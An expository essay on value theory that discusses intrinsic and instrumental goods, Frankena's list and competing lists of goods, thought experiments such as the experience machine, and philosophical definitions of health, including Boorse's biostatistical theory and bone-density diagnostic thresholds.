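# Health, happiness and knowledge as goods that can be defined precisely and still depend on human caring

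## Background: what it means to value something for its own sake

Value theory is the branch of philosophy concerned with what is good and what makes it good. Much of it depends on the distinction between wanting something only for what it leads to and wanting it for its own sake. Health, happiness, truth, knowledge and wisdom are standard examples of the second kind. People can also define each of these precisely enough to check whether a particular person has it. Philosophers have long debated whether this makes such goods objective and what part human wanting still plays in them, both in ethics and in metaethics, the study of what evaluative claims mean and what could make them true.

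### A good, its definition, its measure and the caring behind it

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes wanting to be "healthy and fit", by which he means feeling good in his body, managing complicated physical tasks comfortably, and losing the clumsiness that too much laptop time has left him with. This standard is hard to apply in the rush of an ordinary day, so he adopts the easy rule of taking more steps. After a few months he asks whether the walking has made him happier and whether his body works better. Depending on the answer, he keeps the rule, adds other goals to it or drops it.

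The health the woman wants is a condition of her body, and perhaps of her mind. A definition of health states what counts as being in that condition, and people can disagree about the definition while looking at the same body. The World Health Organization's 1946 definition, which the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova cites in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, requires complete physical, mental and social well-being, not merely the absence of disease. Suppose the woman has no disease but also has no friends. She is not healthy by the 1946 definition, but she is healthy by a narrower one that requires only the absence of disease, even though her condition is the same in both cases.

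A woman who buys a step counter because she cares about her health gets a measure of it, meaning a procedure that assigns a number to the good. The measure fits health loosely, since an hour of swimming may add nothing to the count. If she stopped caring about her health tomorrow, her blood pressure would not change, the definition of health would classify her as before, and the counter would still count her steps. People can also care about a good well before they define it. Nguyen, for example, knows roughly what he wants from his body but finds it difficult to express.

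Someone who calls health objective might mean that health is a real condition, that its definition is exact, that measurements of it are reliable, or that it deserves to be wanted. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

### Terminal and instrumental value

A woman who buys a step counter might say that it gets her walking, and that she walks to be healthy. Asked why she wants to be healthy, she might say that she simply does, or she might give a further reason. David Hume put the same questions to an imaginary man in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 enquiry into morals. The man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If Hume then asks why he hates pain, he has no reason to give. The man could also answer that he needs health to do his work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure, but he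 has no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concludes that such a chain of reasons cannot go on forever, so something must be desirable on its own account.

A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. An instrumental value is something she values because it leads to something else she values. The counter has only instrumental value for the woman. Health is a terminal value for her if she would still want it after setting aside everything it brings her.

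Hume's argument gives a reason to think that every chain of wants ends somewhere, but not that all chains end in the same place. His choice of pain and pleasure as the stopping points is a further claim, and someone else might stop at health. A circle of wants would also avoid an endless chain (health for the sake of work, work for money, money for doctors, doctors for health), but a person who wanted nothing in the circle for itself would have no reason to pursue any of it.

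Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives the distinction a mathematical form. His example is a man deciding whether to give penicillin to his sister, who has pneumonia. The model contains a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function U that assigns a number to each outcome, and a function P that gives the probability of each outcome if he takes a given action. He picks the action with the highest expected utility:

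EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action), summed over all the outcomes.

His sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if he gives the penicillin and 0.3 if he does not. The expected utilities are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so he gives it. U includes his terminal value, her life, but not penicillin, which has value to him only through P. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, but the utility of her survival would stay at 1. Similarly, if the woman with the step counter learned that walking did nothing for her health, she would stop caring about the count but would still want to be healthy.

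A terminal value need not override everything else. The brother in Yudkowsky's essay would withhold the penicillin if saving his sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. It would be odd to conclude from this that he wanted her alive only as a means to keeping the Earth intact. He has more than one terminal value, and in this case they conflict.

A thing can have both kinds of value, and health is an old example. In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon sorts goods into three classes. People welcome harmless pleasures only for themselves, but they want knowledge, sight and health both for themselves and for their results. They accept the third class, laborious things such as exercise, medical treatment and money-making, only for their results. In the decision model, health can have its own place in the utility function and can also raise the probability of other outcomes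 in that function, such as doing one's work or playing with one's children. A person who found out that good health had done nothing for her career would value it somewhat less, but she would still value it for itself.

Aristotle thought that honour, pleasure, reason and virtue were like this too, since people would choose each of them even if nothing resulted, but also choose them for the sake of happiness. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) argues that for Aristotle the two roles are connected, because some activities are worth choosing as ends only if they are also useful. She mentions recreation and exercise, whose usefulness may be essential to what they are. This seems true to life, since the woman may come to love her morning walk for itself and still think it silly to continue if it were ruining her knees.

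### Valued, good, and good for someone

What people value is a separate question from what is good. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, complains that philosophers often conflate two distinctions. The distinction between ends and means concerns how people value things, while the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns where a thing's value comes from. Rae Langton (2007), who takes both distinctions from Korsgaard, starts from the idea of things that have their value in themselves. A person can value something as an end even though its value comes from elsewhere. For example, a widow may treasure a cheap ring for no further purpose, although only its history with her husband makes it worth treasuring.

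Three claims about health are easy to confuse. "People value health in itself" is a psychological claim, which a good enough survey could test. "Health is good in itself" is a stronger claim, and it could be false even if everyone valued health in itself. "Health is good for the person who has it" is a claim about well-being, meaning what benefits a particular person.

Hume's chain of questions ends in something a man wants, whereas a similar chain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) ends in something good. It is good to help people in need because it is good that they have what they need, perhaps because this pleases them. If each thing gets its goodness from the next, the explanation must reach something that gets its goodness from nothing else. Moving from what people want to what is good requires the premise that whatever people want for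 its own sake is good, which few people accept without qualification. As Korsgaard notes in the 1986 paper, people commonly believe that a malicious pleasure may be bad in itself, and that someone can fail to care about a thing that is good.

Being good for someone is different from being good in itself. Suppose John is a healthy villain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone could consistently grant that John's health benefits him but deny that it is good in itself, or even insist that it is bad because he is a villain. John's well-being is what is good for him, while goodness overall is what anyone would have reason to favour after taking everything into account, including the people John will hurt.

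Korsgaard (2025) denies that anything can be good overall without being good for someone. In manuscript chapters she circulated as *Natural History of the Good Selections*, she argues that being good for someone explains why a thing is good at all. She could still say that John's health is good for him and bad for his victims. Early in the twentieth century, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore held nearly the opposite view, that a good thing's intrinsic goodness is a property of its own, whatever its relation to anyone.

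### Three senses of "objective"

Alexandrova reports that a survey by Marianne Janack found at least twenty meanings of "objective" in contemporary philosophy of science alone, and that Heather Douglas sorted them into three broad groups. A slightly different set of three is more useful for goods such as health. In the first sense, a claim is objective if people can check it by an agreed procedure. In the second, it is objective if it does not depend on the judge's opinion, so that whoever makes the judgment can get it wrong. In the third, it is objective if it does not depend on anyone's attitudes, and would hold whatever people desired, approved of or cared about. A claim that is not objective in this third sense is attitude-dependent.

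A fact can be checkable by an agreed procedure, independent of observers' opinions, or independent of everyone's attitudes, without being all three. Anyone can check who won a beauty contest by adding up the marks, but the marks record the judges' opinions. Whether Julius Caesar had epilepsy does not depend on what historians think, though there may never be an agreed way to settle it. A psychologist can be mistaken about whether a woman is satisfied with her life, so her satisfaction does not depend on his opinion. It does depend on her own attitude, because being satisfied with one's life is an attitude.

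For health, we can use the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel's example of anaemia. Once doctors have settled how little haemoglobin counts as anaemia, a laboratory can test a blood sample, and a second laboratory should get the same result. A doctor or patient who thinks the patient looks fine may be wrong. As Alexandrova explains, Nagel called this sort of judgment estimating, because the doctor judges how far the patient shows the features of some standard. In appraising, the doctor also endorses the standard as an ideal and judges the patient by it. One can therefore accept that estimates of health can be checkable and independent of the judge's opinion without appraising anything.

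Philosophers still dispute whether it is good not to be anaemic, and whether it would be good even if nobody minded. Korsgaard's 1986 paper sets out three positions on this question, including subjectivism and objectivism. Subjectivists tie goodness to some psychological state, such as pleasure or desire, so for them health is good because people enjoy it or want it. Objectivists, with Moore as the model, say that people ought to want health because it is good. Subjectivism easily explains why people care about good things, but has trouble accounting for good things that someone doesn't care about. Objectivism allows that people can fail to care about what is good, but makes it look like an accident that they are able to care about it.

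Her third position, which she calls rationalist and draws from Kant, is meant to keep both advantages. It holds that a thing is good if there is a sufficient practical reason to bring it about. The reason starts from human needs and desires, as the subjectivist says, but it must also pass a test that some desires fail. On this view, the human need for health gives us an initial reason to pursue it, and we then have to work out whether that reason is sufficient. All three positions are compatible with the same laboratory results, so a blood test can't help us choose between them.

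### What a definition leaves to choose

Even when a good can be defined precisely, people still have to choose which definition to use. A woman with no disease and no friends is healthy on one definition and not on another. People also have to weigh health against other goods. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things that have seemed good in themselves includes life, consciousness, adventure and a good reputation, and an hour the woman spends walking is an hour she does not spend reading or out at dinner. People may also choose whether to care about health, if caring is something they can choose. A subjectivist and an objectivist could agree on every definition and every measurement and still disagree about whether a man who doesn't care about his own health is making a mistake.

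Precision also carries a risk. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a woman who shakes her wrist until her step counter reads 8,000 meets her target without improving her health.

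## Listing the candidate goods and testing which are valued for themselves

Frankena's textbook *Ethics* (1973) lists most of the things that philosophers have thought good in themselves. One rough group is conditions of a living creature: life, consciousness, activity, health and strength. Another is feelings, from particular pleasures to lasting contentment. Truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom form a third group, and beauty and the experience of it form a fourth. Others concern character and other people: virtue, love, friendship, cooperation, a just distribution of good and bad things, and a good reputation. The rest describe how a life goes, and include harmony, power, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, security, adventure and novelty.

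Frankena's long list has gaps. He gave religious experience no entry of its own because it presupposes that God exists, though he expected communion with God to come under knowledge and love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the list also omits wildernesses and animal species, in which more and more people find intrinsic value.

### What Frankena offered the list as

Frankena's list is often quoted without the chapter around it. Yudkowsky, for example, presents it in *William Frankena's list of terminal values* as a list of things valued in themselves. In Frankena's book, it is a list of candidates considered by philosophers who refuse to infer what is good from what people happen to desire. These philosophers go through the things people treat as ends and ask, "What sorts of things is it rational to desire for their own sakes?"

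Frankena's own view is that everything can stay on the list, provided that the *experience* of each thing is what is good in itself. He thinks that a truth nobody knows has no intrinsic value, though knowing or believing it may, and that beauty is good only because contemplating it is rewarding. He borrows Aristotle's remark that a man can be virtuous while asleep, when nothing of intrinsic value is going on. He does not apply the rule to health, but it seems to have the same consequence there. A woman in a dreamless sleep may be in perfect health, but on Frankena's rule the good would lie in feeling well and moving easily when she wakes up, rather than in the condition of her body.

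He thinks two features make such experiences good. One is satisfaction of some kind, which he considers necessary. The other is excellence by a standard suited to the activity, which makes a satisfying experience better. For example, when a gymnast enjoys her routine, her skill adds to its value beyond her enjoyment.

Not everything on the list is an experience or an activity, and Frankena moves some entries to other parts of his account. He says a good life has a content, a pattern and what the philosopher A. N. Whitehead called a "subjective form". The content consists of enjoyable activities, many of them also excellent. The pattern is how those activities are arranged. Plato wanted harmony, while Whitehead wanted novelty and adventure to alternate with continuity and tradition. Frankena doubts that any single pattern suits everyone, because some people need more peace and others more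 adventure. Subjective form is the attitude with which someone lives. Whitehead favoured reverence, and Frankena adds autonomy, rationality and perhaps love. His account is therefore much more structured than the list that circulates under his name.

### The classic lists compared

Most philosophers who have considered the candidates have accepted far fewer. In the *Philebus*, as Frankena summarises it, Plato ranked measure and proportion first, then wisdom, then the sciences, arts and true opinion, and put painless pleasures last. In *The Ideal*, the final chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore wrote that personal affection and the enjoyment of beautiful things were by far the greatest goods anyone could imagine. W. D. Ross recognised four goods in 1930, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and justice, by which he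 meant happiness in proportion to merit.

Two later lists have influenced discussions of well-being. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), named life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), illustrated objective list theory, the view that several things benefit a person whether or not that person wants them. His examples were moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and the awareness of true beauty.

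| Candidate from Frankena's survey | Moore | Ross (1930) | Finnis | Parfit's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | as part of larger goods | yes | yes | yes |
| Pleasure | some pleasures | yes | no | no |
| Virtue | no separate entry | yes, ranked first | close to practical reasonableness | moral goodness |
| Beauty or aesthetic experience | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Love or friendship | yes | no | yes | being a good parent |
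| Just distribution | no | yes | no | no |
| Health | no | no | as part of life | no |
| Reputation | no | no | no | no |
| Novelty | no | no | no | no |

Knowledge is the only candidate in every column. Pleasure and virtue are on most philosophers' lists in some form, but Finnis and Parfit do not give pleasure a separate entry. Reputation and novelty are on none of the lists. Health is on almost none, which is surprising because people so readily give it as an example of an end.

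The lists differ partly because these philosophers were answering different questions. Moore and Ross asked what makes the world better, whereas Finnis and Parfit asked what makes a life go well for the person living it. A just distribution can improve a world without improving any particular life, which helps explain why only Ross lists it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross also took virtue, knowledge and pleasure to be states of mind, and justice to be a relation between states of mind. A bodily condition such as health could hardly qualify. Finnis started from the basic aspects of human flourishing and counted bodily health as part of life. The absence of health from Ross's list is therefore better evidence of the kind of thing he was looking for than of his having examined health and rejected it.

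Even a single author's list can change. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross’s Theories of the Right and the Good*, notes that by 1939 Ross had replaced knowledge with intellectual and artistic activities, and pleasure with the innocent pleasure of other people. Before and after this change, Ross held that no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. Skelton finds this implausible, since a small loss of virtue seems worth accepting to prevent a great deal of suffering. Disagreements like these are one reason critics call such lists arbitrary. Philosophers have tried to make the lists less arbitrary by devising tests that an item must pass to stay on them.

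### Asking what it is good for

One old test is to keep asking what a thing is good for, as Hume did with the man who exercised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this test to health. Moderate eating and regular exercise are good because they promote health. If someone then asks what is good about being healthy, the answer may be some further good, or it may be that being healthy is simply a good way to be. The poet and classical scholar A. E. Housman gave the second kind of answer about knowledge. Frankena reports that Housman admitted learning is useful but thought it should be valued for its own sake.

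This test is good at finding things that people want only as means. Hardly anyone, asked why she takes antibiotics, says that she values taking them for its own sake. But the test can also admit things that don't belong on the list. John Stuart Mill observed that people first seek both money and knowledge as means to happiness and may later come to want them for themselves. A miser's answers stop at money just as a scientist's stop at knowledge. The questions can show that the miser values money for its own sake, but not whether he is right to.

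The test can also remove too much, because people may want health both for itself and for its results. The American philosopher John Dewey found such overlaps in most of what people do, and thought they broke down the distinction between ends and means. Frankena draws the milder conclusion that we should look for both kinds of value in the same activity. Being able to answer "What is it good for?" is therefore no evidence that a thing lacks value of its own. To find out whether it does, we would have to take its other benefits away.

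### Imagining a good on its own

In *The Ideal*, Moore uses an isolation test, asking the reader to imagine that a thing exists entirely by itself and to judge whether its existence would still be good. He meant the test partly to keep people from confusing what they cannot do without with what is good in itself. His example is freedom, which he thinks has no value in itself, though he grants that possibly nothing very good could exist in this world without it. Applied this way, the test would remove freedom from Frankena's list.

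Health also does poorly on this test. A universe containing only one healthy body, forever asleep and dreamless, would not seem much better than an empty universe, or better than one in which the sleeper had a diseased kidney. Someone who shares this reaction has some reason to doubt that health is good in itself, although it may still be good for whoever has it.

Moore's own verdict on knowledge is that it has little or no value by itself. He nevertheless calls it an absolutely essential part of the highest goods. These two claims fit together because of his principle of organic unities, according to which the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts:

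V(A together with B) may differ from V(A) + V(B).

He illustrates this with Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. A man who felt the right emotion without being conscious of the notes or the relations between them would have something of little worth, and so would a man who heard every note without grasping any melody or harmony. But hearing the music properly and being moved by it is a great good. To use made-up numbers, the emotion and the hearing might each be worth 1 alone but 20 together. Testing the parts separately and adding the results would then undervalue the whole by 18.

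If Moore is right about this, failing the isolation test is not enough reason to remove an item from the list. It shows only that the item is worth little alone, and nobody ever has knowledge or health alone. Several of the candidates can't even be imagined alone, since mutual affection requires two people, reputation requires an audience, and knowledge requires someone who knows. People who try to isolate knowledge probably imagine a bored mind reciting facts in the dark, and they may be judging the boredom rather than the knowledge.

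The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to repair the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his first attempt, on which a state of affairs has intrinsic value if its goodness or badness could be all the goodness or badness in the world. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee found faults in the details in 1981. Chisholm then revised the test so that the state is isolated only in the mind of the person judging. We contemplate the state as such, without reference to its circumstances or consequences, and ask what attitude towards it would be fitting. Health passes this version more easily. It seems fitting, even for someone unmoved by the lonely sleeper, to welcome a stranger's being healthy without considering what she will do with her health. But the result now depends almost entirely on the judgment about what is fitting, and people who disagree about health may well disagree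 about that too.

### Comparing two worlds that differ in one good

Another approach is to vary one good and hold the others fixed. Ross argued for knowledge this way in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two states of the universe with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, distributed equally justly, but with people in the second understanding the nature and laws of the universe far better. He thought nobody could doubt that the second state was better.

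Ross's comparison avoids the main difficulty with isolation because it keeps knowledge together with the things that normally accompany it. For the same reason, it settles less than Ross wanted. If the better-informed universe is better, the comparison doesn't show whether this is because knowledge is good in itself or because, as Moore believed, knowledge improves the enjoyments and friendships around it.

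Keeping everything else equal is also difficult. Suppose two populations have the same pleasures, knowledge and virtue, but one is healthy and the other has widespread disease. To keep the pleasures equal, we must suppose that the diseases do not hurt, tire or frighten anyone, and that nobody misses anything by dying early. It is then doubtful whether they are diseases at all. A reader who still prefers the healthy population may be relying on experience that illness hurts, instead of imagining the case as described. The comparison is more trustworthy for knowledge, because we can easily imagine someone who knows no astronomy and is no less cheerful for it.

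Moore used a rougher comparison in 1912 against hedonism, the view that pleasure alone is good in itself. He compared a world containing only pleasure with a world containing slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist has to prefer the first world, which Moore found absurd, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Many readers will agree with him, but they won't know which of the four additions persuaded them. A hedonist can also reply that love and knowledge are such dependable sources of pleasure that nobody manages to imagine the second world as less pleasant.

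### The experience machine

The best-known of these thought experiments comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that scientists could use to stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she was really floating in a tank. Once inside, she would not know it was an illusion. Nozick asked readers whether they would plug in for life. He expected them to refuse, and concluded that people care about things besides how their lives feel from the inside.

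Moore had proposed something similar seventy years earlier. He imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and the company of admirable people, but neither the scenery nor the people are real. He judged a universe containing only this person to be greatly inferior to one in which the scenery and companions existed just as the person believed.

Moore saw that such a judgment might have other sources, and he tried to exclude them. False beliefs normally lead to disappointment, so he made the illusion complete and permanent. Real companions are also good in themselves, so the second universe contains more good things to begin with. He therefore turned to inanimate scenery. He allowed that unobserved beauty might have a little value, but far too little to account for the difference he felt between admiring a real landscape and imagining one. He also described a misdirected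 affection, in which someone loves a worthy person but the qualities that really exist belong to another, exactly similar person. Both people exist, so no good is missing, but Moore still thought this less satisfactory than loving the very person one believes oneself to love.

Moore inferred that a true belief in the reality of what one loves or admires adds greatly to the value of the whole experience. This is narrower than the claim that knowledge is good, since it does not imply that memorising a telephone directory is valuable. He thought that most knowledge matters chiefly for its usefulness.

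Nozick's version is more vivid but less careful in one respect, because he asked people what they would do, whereas Moore asked which universe is better. People might refuse to climb into a tank because they distrust the scientists, have children to bring up, or prefer the life they have simply because it is the one they have, which is known as status quo bias. If status quo bias explains most of the refusals, they are poor evidence that contact with reality is valuable.

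The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in a study published in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked participants to imagine that they had been living in such a machine all along, by mistake, and could either stay or return to their real lives. Participants who were told nothing about their real lives split roughly evenly, while most of those who were told they were prisoners in reality preferred to stay. Dan Weijers later tried to reduce the bias further by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already divided his time between the machine and the real world. Their answers were again much more evenly split than answers to Nozick's original question.

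These results weaken the inference from "almost everyone refuses" to "almost everyone values reality for itself", but they support hedonism less than it may seem. Someone who cared only about how life feels would have no reason to leave a pleasant machine for an unknown reality, but about half of De Brigard's participants said they would leave. Those who chose to stay may have done so out of loyalty to the people they remembered loving inside the machine. The prison case is even harder to interpret, because someone can value reality a great deal without valuing it more than staying out of prison. The experiments also record what people say they would choose, whereas Moore asked which life is better.

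The experience machine can also test whether health is valued for itself, though the result is rather different from the one Moore got with his sleeper. Suppose a man feels fit and strong in the machine while his real muscles waste away, and the machine keeps him alive as long as he would have lived outside. Some people will think he has lost something, while others will think the decline of a body he never uses is no loss. The case still separates being healthy from feeling healthy, a distinction that Frankena's rule about experience tends to obscure.

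### Whether the list reduces to pleasure

Hedonists have a simpler proposal for the list, which is to replace all of it with one entry. The older argument for this comes from psychology. Eudoxus and Epicurus in ancient Greece, and Mill in the nineteenth century, held that pleasure is what everyone ultimately aims at. Frankena sets the argument out as a valid syllogism:

1. People desire pleasure, and only pleasure, as an end.
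2. Whatever people desire as an end, and only that, is good as an end.
3. So pleasure, and only pleasure, is good as an end.

Aristotle accepted something like the second premise and denied the first. People want to understand things, and they feel pleasure when they succeed because understanding was what they wanted. On this account, the psychological hedonist mistakes the satisfaction of reaching a goal for the goal itself. Frankena adds the paradox of hedonism, which is that people tend to find pleasure when they are absorbed in something else and miss it when they deliberately aim at it. He does not think this refutes hedonism as a theory of what is good, but it does remove one of the main reasons for believing it.

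The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, a hedonist who taught Moore, based his case on a review of the candidates, much as Moore and Ross later would, rather than on psychology. He argued first that only desirable states of consciousness are good in themselves, and second that states of consciousness are desirable in themselves only so far as they are pleasant. If health is a condition of the body, the first step would rule it out and leave only the feeling of being well. Under the second step, this feeling would count as good in itself only because it is agreeable. Knowledge would be ruled out in the same way, leaving only the pleasure of knowing things.

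Sidgwick admitted, in a passage Skelton quotes, that "cultivated persons" take knowledge and art to be ends independently of the pleasure they give. But he argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that common sense praises such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. Aristotle, however, would predict much the same pattern. If people enjoy getting what they independently value, the things they value most will usually bring the most enjoyment, so we cannot tell from the pattern whether the valuing or the enjoyment came first.

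Moore partly agreed with Sidgwick's first step. He thought that beauty nobody perceives has some value, but so little that it hardly counts beside the enjoyment of beauty. He objected mainly to the second step, again using organic unities. Even if every valuable experience contains pleasure and would have no value without it, the pleasure need not be responsible for all the value, just as the emotion was not responsible for all the value of hearing the symphony. Moore suggests comparing a quantity of pleasure on its own with various enjoyments that contain the same quantity. Some of these enjoyments seem much better than the pleasure alone, and some much worse.

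Malicious pleasures are the most awkward for Sidgwick. Many pluralists, who hold that several things are good in themselves, say that enjoying another person's suffering is bad in itself. Frankena says more cautiously that malicious pleasure may still be good as pleasure, but that a moral defect in it makes it bad overall. Hedonists can accept the first claim but not the second, because it treats something other than pleasure or pain as bad in itself.

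Frankena's position is a compromise. He agrees with the hedonists that nothing is good in itself unless it is satisfying in some way, and that being enjoyable is enough to make an experience good, such as enjoying a sharp cheese, unless some defect cancels it out. But he distinguishes pleasure from happiness, contentment and other forms of satisfaction. He thinks these differ in kind, so they can't be added up in a common unit. He also denies that the most satisfying experience is always the best, because excellence counts as well. He considers the arguments for this last point plausible but admits they are not conclusive.

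This position is attractive, but much depends on what "experience" means. When Frankena replaces truth with the experience of truth, he means knowing it or believing it, and whether someone knows a thing depends partly on facts outside her mind. Suppose two women take the same delight in a friend's affection, but the first woman's friend is fond of her and the second's is a skilful impostor. If only how their lives feel matters, they are equally well off while the deception lasts, and Sidgwick would have to agree. Anyone who thinks the first woman has something more must keep at least one good besides pleasure on the list.

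## Defining health

The thought experiments about a healthy sleeper and a healthy villain rely on our already knowing what health is, but philosophers of medicine disagree about how to define it. Some define health as the absence of disease and try to define disease using biology alone. Others think nobody can say which conditions are diseases without judging which are bad for people. The American philosopher Christopher Boorse gave the best-known biological definition in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), and much of the later debate consists of objections to it.

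### Health as normal functioning

Philosophers call Boorse's account the biostatistical theory, because it combines biological functions with statistics. It has four steps.

Boorse begins with a reference class, the group against which we compare an individual's functioning to decide whether it is normal. He requires a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, which in practice means an age group of one sex of one species, such as girls aged seven to nine. If we compared everyone with the whole species, we could not explain why being unable to walk is abnormal in an adult but not in a baby.

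Next he defines a normal function as what a part typically contributes to the survival and reproduction of the members of that class. He thinks of an animal as a hierarchy of means and ends, with survival and reproduction at the top. Cells make compounds that allow muscles to contract, the muscles allow a spider to spin a web, and the web keeps the spider fed. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, since the noise doesn't contribute to survival or reproduction. A lucky accident does not create a function either. If a squirrel escaped a passing car because its tail caught in a crack, protection from cars would still not be a function of squirrel tails.

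In the third step, Boorse defines health as the readiness of every internal part to perform all its normal functions, on the occasions that typically call for them, with at least typical efficiency. He says "readiness" to account for cases like the haemophiliac who never gets cut. The haemophiliac is still unhealthy, because his blood could not clot if it had to. Boorse says "at least" so that a distance runner with an exceptional heart counts as healthy. Efficiency means how well a process serves survival and reproduction, not how much of it there is, so an overactive thyroid functions badly even though it produces plenty of hormone.

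Finally, a disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency. Let e be the efficiency with which a patient's organ performs its function, m the average efficiency in the reference class, and d some distance below the average. The organ is diseased when

e < m − d.

Boorse uses "disease" far more broadly than most people do, to include broken bones, gunshot wounds and drowning. He has to, because he defines health as the absence of disease. If injuries were not diseases, someone killed by one could count as perfectly healthy.

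### Why Boorse thinks the definition is value-free

Boorse agrees that health is usually desirable, but he denies that a condition is a disease because it is undesirable. Being short can spoil a person's life more than a minor allergy does, but only the allergy is a disease. A disease can also be welcome. Cowpox could save someone's life during a smallpox epidemic, and short-sightedness could keep a man out of the infantry.

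Boorse also denies that diseases are simply whatever doctors treat. Doctors perform cosmetic surgery and prescribe contraceptives without thinking that a large nose or fertility is a disease, and they recognise many diseases that they cannot treat. He therefore separates theoretical health, the absence of disease, from practical health, which is roughly the absence of anything that needs treatment. What needs treatment depends partly on values, but he thinks that what counts as a disease does not.

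The best evidence for Boorse's view is how well it explains some odd features of medical classification. A diabetic who controls her condition with daily injections still has diabetes, whereas someone who controls scurvy by eating oranges no longer has scurvy, because the human body typically makes insulin but not vitamin C. Haemophilia is a disease but the inability to regrow a severed arm is not, because in our species blood typically clots and arms do not regrow. It is hard to see how asking which conditions are worse to have could give these results. In Nagel's terms, a doctor who applies Boorse's theory is estimating rather than appraising.

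Boorse admits that defining health involves some choices. Biologists could put other goals at the top of the hierarchy, such as the survival of the species or of the genes, and he chooses individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to use those goals. Once biologists have chosen a goal, whether kidneys contribute to it is a matter of fact. He also says that the distance d "can only be conventionally chosen", but he thinks the exact line seldom matters in practice, since most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. The line does matter a great deal for bone density.

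### A bone scan with two scores

A scanner measures how much mineral there is in a patient's bones, and doctors report the result in two ways. The T-score compares her with young women and the Z-score compares her with people of her own age:

T = (her density − average for young women) / standard deviation for young women

Z = (her density − average for her age) / standard deviation for her age

*Assessment of osteoporosis at the primary health-care level* (2007), the report of a World Health Organization scientific group, written by John Kanis, gives the usual diagnostic threshold. A patient has osteoporosis if her T-score is −2.5 or lower. The T-score is the number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely a group's results are spread, between her bone density and the average of a reference group. The recommended reference group is American women aged 20 to 29, measured at the neck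 of the thigh bone. On one manufacturer's scanner, the threshold is 0.577 grams per square centimetre.

Suppose that young women average 0.877 with a standard deviation of 0.12, which gives that threshold, and that women of 75 average 0.625 with the same spread. A 75-year-old with a density of 0.565 has

T = (0.565 − 0.877) / 0.12 = −2.6

Z = (0.565 − 0.625) / 0.12 = −0.5.

She has osteoporosis by the usual definition, but her bone density is ordinary for her age. If densities follow a normal curve, about three in ten women her age have less dense bones than she does. Kanis reports a similar pattern in Sweden, where 6.3% of women aged 50 to 54 fall below the threshold, compared with 37.5% of those aged 75 to 79. If doctors applied the same cut-off to Z-scores, fewer than 1% of women would fall below it at any age.

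An old woman's bone density is a fact about her, but people chose the comparison group and the cut-off. They chose young women as the comparison group because they were concerned about fractures. A woman's risk of a hip fracture rises about 2.6 times for each standard deviation by which her hip density falls, and comparing her with other old women would hide the bone loss they have all suffered. Concern about fractures is also why doctors compare old men with young women, since the few available studies suggest that a man and a woman with the same hip density run a similar risk of breaking a hip. The cut-off was a compromise that took in about 30% of women past the menopause when a WHO group first adopted it in 1994, which was close to their lifetime risk of this kind of fracture.

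None of this fits Boorse's method, which would compare the woman with others of her own age. He could answer that thin bones are a cause of future injury, not a disease. He himself distinguishes conditions that are unhealthy in themselves from those that merely tend to produce disease. His example is the appendix, which is not a disease, although people who have one can get appendicitis. This answer is coherent, but Boorse tests his definition against what is classed as a disease in medicine, and that includes osteoporosis.

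### Kingma's objection to the reference classes

In a reference class containing only very heavy drinkers, most members have damaged livers, so a damaged liver is typical of the class and, by Boorse's formula, healthy. Nobody accepts this result. Elselijn Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, uses the example to argue that Boorse must explain why age and sex define appropriate classes and heavy drinking does not. He cannot give the obvious explanation, that being old or female is a normal variation while having a damaged liver is a disease, because he would then be defining disease in terms of disease.

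Kingma looks for a better explanation of what makes a reference class appropriate in Boorse's phrase "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design". If "natural" means occurring in nature, people with pneumonia are a natural class. If it means common, short-sighted people are one and queen bees are not. "Uniform" does not exclude people with a genetic syndrome, who can resemble one another closely. "Design" might mean what is genetically determined, but so is Huntington's disease. It might also mean what natural selection maintains, but selection maintains sickle-cell anaemia. Kingma concludes that no empirical fact makes "women" an appropriate class and "short-sighted people" an inappropriate one.

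Jakub Wiśniewski (2012), in *A Note on Being Healthy*, suggested defining the classes by their members' prospects of survival and reproduction. This seems unpromising, because Boorse introduced the classes to separate groups whose prospects differ even when their members are healthy. A healthy man of eighty, for example, has worse prospects on both counts than a healthy man of twenty.

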